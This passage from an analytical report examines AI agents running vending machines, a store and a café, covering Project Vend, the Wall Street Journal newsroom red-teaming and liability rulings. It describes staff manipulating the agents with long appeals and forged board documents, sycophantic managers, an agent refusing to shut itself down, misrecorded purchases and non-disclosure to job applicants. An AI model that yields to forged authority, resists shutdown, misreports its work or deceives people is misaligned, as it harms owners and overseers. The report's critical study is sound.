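The manager's record might look better per sale. Anthropic reports the change in the number of concessions but not how many sales the shop made before and after. If sales doubled, discounts per sale fell by 90% and gifts per sale by 75%, while refunds per sale rose by only half and credits per sale did not rise. The payment links may also have added to the refunds, because a cancelled order has to be refunded if the customer paid in advance, whereas earlier it might have lapsed.

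Even the fall in discounts is hard to credit to the manager, because Anthropic also says that better prompts reduced unwise discounts and that customers had stopped pushing so hard for them. Anthropic says the shop may have started making money in spite of the manager.

### Why the manager kept agreeing

The manager was strict at first, but Backlund says this wore off. Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation and should have a discount, and the manager would make an exception. As the two went back and forth, they gradually came to agree.

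The AI manager had the authority to say no but seldom used it. Disobedience by the agents under it does not seem to have been the problem. Andon Labs' August 2025 report describes a deployment with the same arrangement as Anthropic's shop, two operations agents under a CEO agent. Over several months, Andon Labs never saw an operations agent overrule or sidestep the CEO.

Anthropic's explanation is that the manager ran on the same model as Claudius and so shared many of its deficiencies. A second opinion is most useful when the two reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose each agent alone would accept 30% of bad requests. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 9% of bad requests (0.3 × 0.3) would get past both. If the same requests fooled both agents, 30% would still get through, and the manager would only add delay and token costs. The true figures are unknown, but two copies of one model,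 both trained to be helpful, are probably closer to the second case. For instance, when an employee proposed an illegal contract to fix the price of onions, neither agent objected.

The manager had a different prompt, which Andon Labs had made as hard-nosed as it could. Petersson suspects that a prompt has less influence as a conversation gets longer. After the agents have talked for a few hours, their context consists mostly of their own messages, and they gradually go back to acting like the helpful assistants they were trained to be. Petersson calls this a hypothesis, but it fits Backlund's account of a manager that started strict and softened.

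The arrangement also gave the manager little independent information. It heard about a customer's hardship from Claudius, which the customer had already persuaded. To do better, it would have had to check the story or the sale's margin for itself.

An exchange in the safety report shows how two agents can talk each other into a bad idea. A customer suggested stocking gym membership cards. Before researching the idea, the operations agent announced that it could bring in more than $500 a month with "zero risk", and promised a proposal within two hours. The CEO agent repeated the revenue and risk claims and called the plan an "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION", when a useful manager would have asked what the $500 estimate was based on.

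When left alone overnight, Claudius and Seymour Cash sometimes chatted for hours about "eternal transcendence" instead of business. In one message, an agent described a session of 12 hours and 47 minutes as progress from $0 to $527 plus an infinite pipeline across four continents, documented in 27 notes. When Andon Labs sorted the agents' messages by similarity of meaning, one group was religious or existential in tone. Anthropic likens these exchanges to the "spiritual bliss" it described when it released the Claude 4 models. The owner paid for the tokens used in these exchanges until firmer prompts eventually stopped them.

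Using a different model as the manager might help, since it would share fewer of Claudius's mistakes, but even one from another developer could well be too eager to please. Andon Labs had tried six models in its machines by August 2025 and described all its agents as very sycophantic.

### Checks before quotes

Anthropic says one of its most effective changes was requiring Claudius to look up costs and delivery times before giving a quote. Prices and waiting times went up, but Claudius could keep its promises without losing money. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory, which saves employees from repeating common mistakes.

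Such procedures probably worked better than supervision because they gave the agent a fact it lacked. If Claudius is about to offer a bottle for $20 that costs $24 from the supplier, a manager with the same habits may well find the price reasonable and the customer deserving. Checking the supplier's page shows that the sale would lose $4. The agent also checks before it promises anything, whereas a manager who steps in later has to disappoint a customer who already has a price in writing.

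The evidence for this ranking of the changes is weak, however. Anthropic never removed the checks while keeping everything else the same, and it says the new research tools also helped a lot. Its results also don't establish The Decoder's conclusion that structure raised profits more than raw intelligence did, because the newer models arrived in the same period. A stronger model might have looked up more prices without being told to, and the older one might have ignored the instruction.

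The checks also do little against someone who tries to deceive the agent. Claudius can look up a bottle's price on a supplier's page, but it can't use that page to check whether a customer's story is true. This fits Anthropic's report that Claudius became much better at finding goods, setting prices and completing sales for honest customers, but remained an easy target for staff who tried to trick it. The *Wall Street Journal* reporters who later tested the shop in their newsroom also found ways to get things for free.

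### The machines in 2026

Petersson said in a June 2026 interview with Latent Space that most of the leading AI labs now have a vending machine run by a version of Claudius. The machines have also grown. Anthropic's San Francisco shop has several sets of shelves, and the newest design adds drawers for the odd things people order.

Backlund says in the same interview that the agents run on the latest Sonnet model and that Claudius has become better at not setting prices too low. The manager, Seymour Cash, therefore no longer needs to check each quote. It now takes on new projects, such as a mystery box for customers, while Claudius handles everyday requests. Anthropic thought a similar division of labour had made Clothius a success.

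The agents can now also order from Amazon through a web browser, which led to a clash a few weeks before the interview. Seymour Cash, the manager, told Claudius that it would handle a certain purchase itself and that Claudius should leave it alone. Claudius had already started the checkout, did not read the message in time and cheerfully reported that it had placed the order. Seymour Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had failed to follow its instructions and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job. The clash happened because both agents acted at the same moment, a common problem when two programs share a task, and not because anyone had talked either of them into anything.

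Petersson made a much stronger claim at a *Fortune* conference that month. According to Lichtenberg, he said that the Anthropic machine was doing so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that after a year "I don't actually think humans can do much better."

The first half of this claim has some support, since the shop opened in March 2025 and its steady weekly profits began in October, about six months later. Petersson gave no figures for the second half. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has published a comparison with a person running the same machines for the same customers, and the published profit chart ends in December 2025. Petersson also runs the company that builds these businesses and has an interest in their reputation.

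The claim may still be true, partly because the job is easy. In August 2025, Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that any adult could run a vending machine. Backlund thought a simple program that reordered whatever sold well could also do it adequately, though a great operator would build relationships with suppliers and negotiate lower prices. A human may not do much better than the agent at selling snacks from a fridge. A human shopkeeper would also need a wage, so the agent could be cheaper even if it set slightly worse prices.

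Andon Labs' agents still struggle when many people make requests at once. Before the conference, about 25 *Fortune* editors and reporters tested an agent called Vendo, which had to buy supplies for the attendees. Given dozens of simultaneous requests, it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they weren't. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time. Petersson acknowledged that the agent handles a single task very well but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel.

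## Customers who set out to exploit the shop

By late 2025, Anthropic's shop rarely lost money in a given week, but profit is a poor guide to how much a determined customer could get out of it. Profit reflects all sales, and most customers only want a snack. Someone who sets out to exploit the shop looks for a request that the agent will mishandle, and can then repeat it or tell a colleague. Until that happens, a vulnerable shop can report the same profits as one whose agent would never make the mistake. If the shop clears $1 on each of 50 sales a week, it needs 20 weeks to recover from a single $1,000 mistake.

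A shop's finances also improve when customers stop pushing for deals. Employees had grown tired of doing this with Claudius, the shopkeeper agent, but Anthropic says that was largely because they had moved on to other tricks.

### Onions, an election, a guard and gold

A product engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed now. Seymour Cash, the AI manager, called the idea "Brilliant!" and drew up terms. One supplier was quoting $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, so the manager took the middle of that range, $0.65, and applied it to 400 pounds. The shop would not supply any onions. The engineer would buy them elsewhere in January, and the two sides would then settle the difference between the market price and $0.65:

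payment by the shop = 400 × (January price − $0.65)

If the price rose to $0.80, the shop would owe the engineer $60. If it fell to $0.50, the engineer would owe the shop $60.

| January price per pound | Engineer pays for onions | Settlement | Engineer's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $200 | Engineer pays shop $60 | $260 |
| $0.65 | $260 | None | $260 |
| $0.80 | $320 | Shop pays engineer $60 | $260 |
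| $1.30 | $520 | Shop pays engineer $260 | $260 |

The engineer would spend $260 whatever happened to the price of onions, because the shop had taken on all the risk for free. Even if rises and falls were equally likely, the shop would only break even on average. It could not gain more than $260, since the price can't fall below zero, but its possible loss had no limit. A fee of five cents a pound would have brought in $20. The manager also had no forecast for January, only a supplier's current price range, so a customer who knew more about onions could have chosen a good moment to ask.

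The engineer's original request was close to an ordinary pre-order, to which the shop could have added a markup. The manager turned it into a bet with no margin, although it had elsewhere told Claudius never to price below a 50% margin. It cancelled the deal and apologised for "the initial overreach" only after another employee mentioned the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that, according to Anthropic, bans such contracts.

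Claudius had just as much trouble judging claims about people. During the staff vote on a name for the manager agent, an employee called Mihir proposed "Big Dawg". A colleague told Claudius that everyone in their part of the organization had voted for it, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. The colleague then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive, apparently confusing naming the manager with choosing one. The people running the project had to take the job back and give it to Seymour Cash.

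An online form, which Claudius could create once it had its phase two tools, would have been a better way to count votes than taking one person's word. The confusion over the title could have cost the shop more than the miscount, because the chief executive was about to get a say over requests for leniency. A customer in that post could have approved their own discounts, though Anthropic does not report that Mihir tried to.

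In another case, an employee reported seeing several people take items from the fridge without paying. Claudius asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, though it did not know who they were. It then offered the employee who had reported the thefts a job as its security officer at $10 an hour. An eight-hour shift would cost $80, about a fifth of the revenue on a day that the manager had praised as excellent. Claudius did not first work out how much the thefts were costing. Another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone and that the pay was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius replied that the job would have needed the chief executive's approval anyway.

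Employees also tried to buy gold bars from the shop below the market price. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone succeeded. Gold is a more dangerous product for such an agent than tungsten cubes or crisps, because it has a public price and ready buyers. A person wants only so many cubes, but can resell discounted gold for a profit and come back for more. A 5% discount on a hypothetical $4,000 bar would cost the shop $200, about as much as it lost during the month-long first trial.

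Some tricks cost the shop no money, such as when staff persuaded Claudius to end all its messages with a particular emoji or sign-off. But they showed that one customer could change how the agent dealt with all the others, and a customer might change prices the same way.

People stepped in to stop the onion contract, the job offer and the false election. In two of these cases, they were employees who happened to be following the conversation and knew the relevant law. Without them, the shop would have had to rely on its AI manager, which had approved the onion contract.

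### The *Wall Street Journal* newsroom

Anthropic's employees tested the shop less as the novelty wore off, so the company looked for new people to challenge it. In late 2025 it handed control of Claudius to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, a setting Anthropic describes as adversarial and outside its control.

According to Wilkins's *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*, which retells the newspaper's experience, the agent ran a large kiosk and started with $1,000. It was told to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It took requests from staff over Slack, set prices and tracked stock. At first a person had to approve its purchases, but later it could place orders of up to $80 on its own.

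The reporters tested the set-ups from both phases of Project Vend. Wilkins does not divide the losses between the two versions, so the old agent and the new one can't be cleanly compared. Only the later set-up had the manager, so whatever went wrong after it stepped in happened with the improvements in place.

At first, Claudius told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 "under any conditions". The Slack channel was then opened to about 70 journalists.

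A crowd of that size is hard to withstand even for an agent that resists nearly everyone. Suppose each journalist independently has a 2% chance of talking the agent into a ruinous decision. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98^70 ≈ 0.76

or about three in four. The 2% is invented, and the reporters were sharing a channel and could learn from one another, which would have raised the odds. One success was also enough to do damage, because a change to the kiosk's prices applied to every customer.

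The first success came after Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, exchanged about 140 messages with Claudius. The agent then announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-For-All", during which everything in the machine would be free for two hours on a Monday. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) describes the argument as an appeal to the agent's "communist roots". It resembles the appeals to fairness that had won discount codes at Anthropic, though Long questioned charging at all. The length of the exchange fits Backlund's impression that long stories work better on agents than quick tricks.

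Claudius presented the giveaway as an economic experiment that would show supply and demand "without price signals". This would have been useless to a shopkeeper, because taking a free chocolate bar doesn't show what someone would pay for one. But the giveaway had a time limit, and the shop could lose at most the stock in the machine.

Another member of staff removed the limit by convincing Claudius of an invented *Wall Street Journal* policy against charging for goods, and prices went to zero. An agent that operates on another organization's premises should take the host's rules seriously, and Claudius may have had no way to look this one up. But a ban on charging conflicted with its instruction to generate profits, and a careful employee who learned of that conflict would have stopped selling and called the owner.

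Other journalists persuaded Claudius to sell more than snacks. It ordered bottles of wine, a live betta fish and a PlayStation 5, which it had said it would never buy. PYMNTS reports that all of these arrived and that the shop gave them away. A PlayStation 5 costs several times the $80 limit, so a person presumably approved that order, and part of the loss was probably due to a human decision.

Seymour Cash, the manager, eventually told Claudius that it had stopped the free promotion and would now wait for sales. Long responded with forged documents in which the company's board suspended the manager's decision-making power and "all for-profit vending activities". The manager resisted somewhat, then gave in, and Claudius made everything free again.

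In Anthropic's own shop, the manager was weak because it approved most of what Claudius asked for. Here the manager made the right decision, then abandoned it when a higher authority appeared to overrule it. Owners normally want a manager to obey the board, so a harsher prompt about profit would not necessarily have helped. The agent needed a way to tell real instructions from forged ones. If the owner sends changes of authority only through a channel that customers cannot write to, the agent can ignore any board paper that a customer supplies. Andon Labs had already seen a simpler version of the problem in another office, where pranksters copied an employee's Slack profile. Sellers can also use false credentials to deceive agents that buy, and Microsoft's researchers tested this danger in their simulated marketplace.

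The trial ended after three weeks, with the agent about $1,000 in debt according to Wilkins and more than $1,000 in the red according to PYMNTS. If these figures are the final balance, the agent had also used up its starting $1,000, for a total loss of about $2,000. If they are the total loss, it had roughly used up its starting money. Either way, it lost several times as much in three weeks as the first Anthropic shop had lost in a month.

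Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, nevertheless called the result "enormous progress" and expected a model like Claudius to one day make its owner a lot of money. Anthropic describes the newsroom trial as red teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws before they matter. Andon Labs took a similar view of the pranks at its office machines.

This is a reasonable defence of the trial. Seventy journalists looking for a good story are about as hostile as a snack kiosk's customers are likely to get, so their success rate is a poor guide to how a kiosk at a railway station would do. The defence gives less support to the claim of "progress". A test designed to find weaknesses can show that they exist, but showing that an agent has fewer than before requires a count of attempts and successes for each version. Neither Graham's remark nor Anthropic's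 account of the trial includes one.

Wilkins goes too far in the other direction by concluding that an AI that makes anybody a lot of money "remains a fantasy". Around the time of the newsroom trial, much the same agent made a profit in most weeks from better-behaved customers at Anthropic. The two results are compatible, and an owner would need to know both.

### Attempts in 2026

The *Fortune* journalists who overloaded Vendo, Andon Labs' purchasing agent, before the magazine's June 2026 conference also tried to trick it. According to Lichtenberg, it refused to buy firearms, edible insects or marijuana (which is legal in Arizona, where the conference took place). One editor used Claude to write a fake letter on the hotel's letterhead that cited senior *Fortune* staff by name and told Vendo to treat the request as officially approved. Vendo rejected that as well.

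Vendo's refusal in the forged-letter test is encouraging, but that test differed from the one with forged board papers in a way that could explain the different results. Petersson responded that he was relieved it was not easy to get illegal goods from AIs, which suggests the letter was meant to support a request for something forbidden. Agents had refused such requests from the start, even in the first Anthropic shop. A letter asking for half-price water bottles would have been a better test of Vendo's loyalty to its owner. Lichtenberg also doesn't describe any attempt to wear the agent down over a hundred messages.

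A *Fortune* staff member then asked Vendo to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. Whether it should have refused depends on whether the staff member had authority over it. The agent would be easy to sabotage if anyone could switch it off, but if its owner couldn't, that would be a much more serious problem than giving away a PlayStation. Lichtenberg does not report a test in which someone with clear authority over the agent made the same request.

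Luna, the agent running Andon Labs' San Francisco store, faced milder pressure from the public. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* reports that its first customer asked for a discount on a book because he might make a YouTube video about the visit. Luna gave him a free sweatshirt, according to RetailWire, but declined when an NBC News reporter tried the same approach for a candle. The gift may have been good business, since publicity can be worth more to a new shop than a sweatshirt. Two requests are too few to show why Luna treated them differently.

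These episodes suggest that newer agents resist some tactics that would probably have worked in 2025. Nobody has published a repeat of the newsroom trial with the same tools, a similar crowd and a newer model, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Whether the owner must honour the price

An owner may not be free to cancel an absurd promise that the agent has made to a customer. The best-known ruling on the subject is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia decided in February 2024. Thompson's *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (2024) describes how Jake Moffatt booked a flight to a grandmother's funeral after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages.

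Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal found this remarkable and said, in a passage that the law firm Lerners quotes, that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which is narrower than a general duty to keep a chatbot's promises. Lerners lists five elements: the company owed the customer a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, the customer relied on the statement, and the customer suffered a loss as a result. Moffatt was honestly mistaken and met the last two. A customer who forges a board paper to get free snacks has not relied on a false statement from the shop, because the customer made the only false statement.

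*Moffatt* therefore does not settle what happens when an agent makes a bargain. Contract law governs that question, and courts have applied it to automated systems before. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental development of law that previously concerned pre-programmed tools, and cites a US case in which a court held an insurer to a contract its computer had made.

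A dispute in Britain is more like the cases involving vending agents. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa discusses a small business whose website chatbot produced a coupon code for 80% off after a customer spent an hour pushing for a larger discount. According to dev.ua, the discount had started at 25% and the customer used the code on £8,000 worth of goods. If that was the full price, the customer would have paid £1,600, and the business would have lost money unless its margin was above 80%. The owner cancelled the order and the customer threatened to sue. The only source for the story is the owner's anonymous post in a Reddit forum for legal advice, and no court has ruled on the dispute.

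Hinojosa analyses the case through apparent authority. Under this doctrine, a deal that a representative had no permission to make can still bind a business if the business's own conduct led the customer to reasonably believe the representative had permission. The British owner could argue that a chatbot meant to help people navigate a website has no authority to set prices, and that nobody who spends an hour pressing it to give in can reasonably believe it does.

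The owner of an AI-run shop has a harder case to make. Claudius had real authority over prices, because its owner had given it the job of setting them and the tool to do so. An internal rule that the manager must approve every financial decision would not normally help the owner, since customers had no way of knowing about it. The owner would have to rely on the customer's behavior instead. Courts in common-law countries generally let a party get out of a contract that the other side obtained by fraud, and often one in which the other side knew the price was a mistake. That would cover the forged board papers, and it might cover the $50,000 of store credit that a customer, Ben, paid for out of the credit itself. It would help much less against a customer who asked for 20% off and got it.

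More recent legal developments make it harder for businesses to blame the software. In March 2026 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. It says that companies are responsible for what an AI agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company built the agent. Fines for breaking consumer law can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes. The CMA's guidance concerns fair treatment of customers and does not settle when a bargain is valid. It would apply most directly to the false statements that Andon Labs' agents made to please people.

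A German court reached a similar position two months later. Eckert (2026), in *Liability for AI*, describes a cosmetic surgery clinic whose chatbot told people that the clinic's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title neither held. A consumer association sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the clinic to stop. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. The court applied competition law, not contract law. Its ruling was not yet final in June 2026, when CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) recorded that the clinic could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

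In practice, publicity may lead a shop to honor a mistaken offer before a court rules on it. In 2026 a chatbot called Quinn at BMW Toronto offered a customer 27,162.79 Canadian dollars for a used car and booked an appointment to complete the deal. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) explains that the customer still owed exactly that amount on the car, and that Quinn had confused the loan balance with the price the dealership would pay. The customer had not tricked anyone. A human employee noticed the error and withdrew the offer, but the dealership reinstated it after CBC News called, so no judge had to decide whether it was binding. The Drive's *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* quotes the sales manager as saying that the company wanted to "do right" by the customer.

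## The San Francisco store and the Stockholm café

Andon Labs' office agents dealt mostly with people who knew that an AI was in charge and enjoyed testing it. In April 2026 the company opened two businesses on public streets, Andon Market in San Francisco and Andon Café in Stockholm. Their agents, Luna and Mona, managed suppliers, staff and the premises as well as prices. The public put far less pressure on them than the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporters had put on Claudius, but both businesses lost money. They had few customers, and the cost of running the agents could use up all their revenue.

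### Luna's store

Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district, at a reported $7,500 a month. The rent totals $270,000 over the term, so the founders made the largest financial commitment themselves, before the agent, Luna, had sold anything. *The AI store manager fired its first human* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna received $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and the instruction to open a store and make a profit. According to a company blog post quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, Luna could "do whatever it wanted" with the premises.

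Luna's system prompt contains instructions to work proactively around the clock and make its own decisions, according to Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*. Luna and its sub-agents can use the store's bank account, email, bookkeeping and security cameras. In an interview with Sherwood News, Luna also listed Stripe for payments, Square for the checkout and Gusto for staff administration. Employees write to Luna on Slack, and customers reach it by picking up a telephone in the store.

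Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, according to Stan. By early December the store had moved to a newer model. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows a tablet on the counter with the name Claude Fable 5.2 on it. Most of the published results come from before December, so they provide little evidence of how the newer model runs a shop.

Because its instruction was so loose, Luna had to decide what kind of shop to open. It designed the brand, though it produced inconsistent versions of the logo, chose the opening hours and commissioned a muralist. Andon Market's website lists art prints, books, games, candles, stationery and artisan food. The books include Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, about the dangers of advanced AI, and Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Luna also ordered too much stock, most famously the candles described in Bloomberg's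 *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). An SFGate reporter who visited in September compared the stock to "white elephant Christmas gifts", according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

One of Luna's better ideas was to let local artists and traders sell through the store. Schäfer reports that they offer tea, ceramics and children's books, and that the store also holds craft evenings. Felix Carson, a clerk, refers interested people to Luna, which negotiates the terms. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post from about two weeks after the opening, Luna mentions art consignment deals. Under consignment, a shop normally pays the maker only after an item sells, so the owner doesn't lose money on unsold prints.

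Luna was less successful with city permits. By September it had still not obtained them for an awning and a shop sign, and Carson told *Der Spiegel* that a human would have got them long before. A boutique that depends on passersby could lose a lot of business without a sign, though nobody has measured how much.

### Prices and the telephone

Claudius lost money in its first months by pricing too low, but Luna overpriced at least one item. Schäfer reports that it offered Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* for $48, although a label gave the regular price as $25.

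The way Luna buys stock may explain the mark-up. It orders much of it from Amazon, where a shop pays roughly what anyone else pays. If the book cost $25 there, selling it at the regular price would have earned nothing, while $48 gives a healthy margin:

margin = ($48 − $25) / $48 ≈ 48%

A bookshop that buys from a wholesaler pays well below the cover price and can make a profit at $25. Luna's price would have protected the owner's margin on each copy sold, but a customer with a phone could find the same book for about half as much. It would have been better to find a cheaper supplier.

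Luna originally planned to have no price tags and have customers phone it for prices. The staff overrode this and labelled the goods, though Luna still set the prices. This probably helped the owner, because a shopper who has to call to learn the price of a candle may simply leave. Tags also give customers fewer reasons to talk to the agent, and the office agents gave away most of their discounts in conversation.

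Paying still involved a phone call when SFGate's reporter visited. The clerk was not allowed to sell a can of Olipop, a soft drink, so the reporter had to order it from Luna. Luna replied that the store did not sell lollipops. After the reporter cleared this up, the sale went through, but it took longer than at an ordinary till and added the cost of the AI model's tokens.

The gifts on record are small. The website invites people in for a free cup of coffee. When *IEEE Spectrum* interviewed Carson about an hour into a shift, two customers had come in, bought nothing and left with free pins and stickers. Many shops give away such things to attract people, and the free sweatshirt for a customer who might make a video is a similar giveaway. These gifts are much smaller than the losses in the newsroom. The store's problem was that it had almost no customers who could ask for concessions.

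### Where the $100,000 went

Andon Labs publishes the store's finances online and on a screen in the shop. SFGate reported in September that $60,000 of the original $100,000 remained. Schäfer, citing *Der Spiegel*, reports that at about the same time the store had just under $62,000 left, had taken in about $25,000 from selling 800 items, and had spent about $26,000 on AI use. The store therefore took in about $31.25 and spent about $32.50 on AI per item sold.

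Rent seems at first to explain nearly the whole fall. Five monthly payments of $7,500, for April to August, come to $37,500, or 94% of the $40,000 that had gone. However, the press reports don't say whether the rent came out of Luna's budget, and the other figures leave little room for it. If the store's takings went back into the budget, then by September Luna had spent

$100,000 + $25,000 − $62,000 = $63,000

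If the AI charges came out of the same budget, they left $37,000 for everything else. Five months' rent would have exceeded that by $500, leaving nothing for stock, wages or the mural. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* put Luna's spending at about $13,000 within weeks of the opening, so the other costs were not trivial. If the takings did not go back into the budget, there was even less to spend. Luna's $100,000 may have covered the rent or the AI charges, but hardly both. Rent therefore accounts for anywhere from none to almost all of the fall, depending on how Andon Labs does its accounting.

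Either way, the balance on the screen understates what the store cost its owner, because it leaves out wages. The table gives a rough account of the first 20 weeks with wages included. It assumes one clerk at $20 an hour for the 56 opening hours a week listed on the website.

| First 20 weeks | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $25,000 | Reported |
| AI use | −$26,000 | Reported |
| Rent, five payments | −$37,500 | Reported monthly rent |
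| One clerk, 56 hours a week | −$22,400 | Assumed wage of $20 an hour |
| Result before paying for any goods | −$60,900 | |

On these figures, rent, AI and a single clerk cost about $4,150 a week. At a 50% margin, the store would have to sell about $8,300 a week to break even, between six and seven times its actual sales. Even if the AI were free, it would have to sell more than four times as much as it did to break even.

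Luna's AI use cost about $1,300 a week, or $67,600 a year, which is roughly what a shop might pay a human manager. This also weakens the argument that an AI manager can succeed by being cheap. Token prices have been falling quickly, so the same work may soon cost much less unless the owner keeps moving the agent to more expensive models.

The latest published figure is hard to interpret. The tablet in KQED's photograph, published on 2 December, shows an unexplained $26,247.21 on one of its buttons. If that is the remaining budget, the store used up roughly $35,000 in under three months, much faster than before. If it is total revenue, the store had sold only about $1,250 more than by the September count, which would mean that trade had almost stopped or that the photograph dates from well before December.

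### Luna as an employer

Luna posted job listings and interviewed applicants by phone, but it did not consistently tell them that it was an AI. This might benefit an owner in the short run if some candidates would otherwise have hung up, but people deciding whether to take a job have good reason to want to know who their manager will be. Luna was told to open a profitable store but was not told to hide that it was an AI, and an owner with a reputation to protect would probably have wanted it to tell applicants.

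Luna hired two full-time workers, whose pay and legal protections Andon Labs guarantees. A scheduling mistake left the store short of staff over the opening weekend, and Luna had to find last-minute cover. Schäfer concluded that Luna, as an employer, disregarded labour law and was far too generous. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) repeats an April SFist headline reporting that Luna paid female employees less. With so few employees, such a gap may reflect a difference between two individuals.

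The best-documented case of generosity concerns an employee who was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy in the spring and then lost track of it. For months it gave warnings and arranged extra training, but went no further. In an account quoted by Barmann, Andon Labs says the lateness left the store closed for hours.

The employee tested Luna in other ways. When the employee asked to buy snacks with the company card, Luna agreed but then withdrew permission, and the employee bought them anyway. Another time, when the employee announced a second trip to the shops, Luna wrote "STOP" because nobody else was there to watch the store.

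Andon Labs eventually stepped in. According to Stan, the company asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended firing the worker, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

The store took in an average of about $22 per opening hour, so the sales lost to a late opening were worth little more than the clerk's wage for the same time. But customers who find a shop shut when its website says it is open may not come back, and a clerk who ignores an instruction about the company card is a risk in any business. Petersson told Business Insider that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner.

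The episode resembles the discounts in the office shops. In both cases, someone in regular contact with the agent wanted leniency and got it, and the absent owner bore the loss. Forgetting clearly contributed, since Luna acted once it had found the policy. But besides restoring the lost document, Andon Labs asked whether the worker was still a good fit, and an agent inclined to please whoever is writing to it could easily take that question as a hint. Reminding Luna of the policy without asking the question would have been a cleaner test of whether memory was the problem.

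After months of avoiding a decision about an unreliable worker, Luna was too quick to fill the vacancy. According to Barmann, within days it had recommended and nearly hired a candidate who might have been underqualified and had missed the first interview appointment.

Petersson denied that the experiment with Luna had shown an AI boss to be more ruthless than a human one. But he also told the magazine *Inc.* that developers increasingly train models to be ruthless and follow goals, which suggests that later models could be more ruthless than Luna. Owners therefore have reason to be cautious about fixing an over-lenient agent by making it pursue profit harder, since the same change could affect how it treats staff.

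### Mona's café

Andon Café opened in Stockholm in mid-April with a budget of about $21,000, roughly a fifth of Luna's. Mona, its agent, runs on Google's Gemini. In May Daily Sabah reported that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left. If the sales went back into the budget, Mona had spent about

$21,000 + $5,700 − $5,000 = $21,700

in a few weeks. A new café has to buy equipment and a first set of supplies, so much of this was presumably a one-off expense.

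Some of Mona's purchases were wasteful. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the first week, when Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and the staff replied that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned ones for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

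Mona also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and four first-aid kits, and repeatedly got the bread order wrong, according to PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop*, which draws on an Associated Press report. At ten sales a day and one napkin per sale, the napkins would last 600 days.

One explanation for repeated orders is the limited context window. Suppose Mona orders gloves on Monday. By Thursday, newer messages from baristas and suppliers have pushed the order and its confirmation out of the window. Mona sees a note that the café needs gloves, finds no order and places another one. It can repeat this every few days, with each order looking reasonable given the information it has. Requiring the agent to check a stock record before every purchase would largely prevent this, as long as somebody kept the record up to date.

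Memory failures do not explain all of Mona's poor purchases. An agent with a perfect record of its past orders could still buy eggs without checking whether the kitchen had a stove. The staff had only just told Mona about the problem when it proposed the high-speed oven. It lacked practical knowledge of the oven, and perhaps a list of the café's equipment. The canned tomatoes solved the spoilage problem Mona had set out to fix, but made the sandwiches worse. It is unclear whether the 3,000 gloves came from several forgotten orders or from one badly judged bulk purchase.

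No customer persuaded Mona to make these purchases. A supplier gains from an order for 3,000 gloves, but there is no report of one pressing Mona to buy them. The baristas could see the kitchen and had no reason to mislead the agent. They corrected it about the eggs at least, but only after it had spent the money.

Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that token costs matched or exceeded revenue on many of those days. If a typical purchase is $8, nine purchases bring in $72, which would pay one barista at $20 an hour for less than four hours. A token bill of $72 would leave nothing from that day's revenue for coffee, milk or labour.

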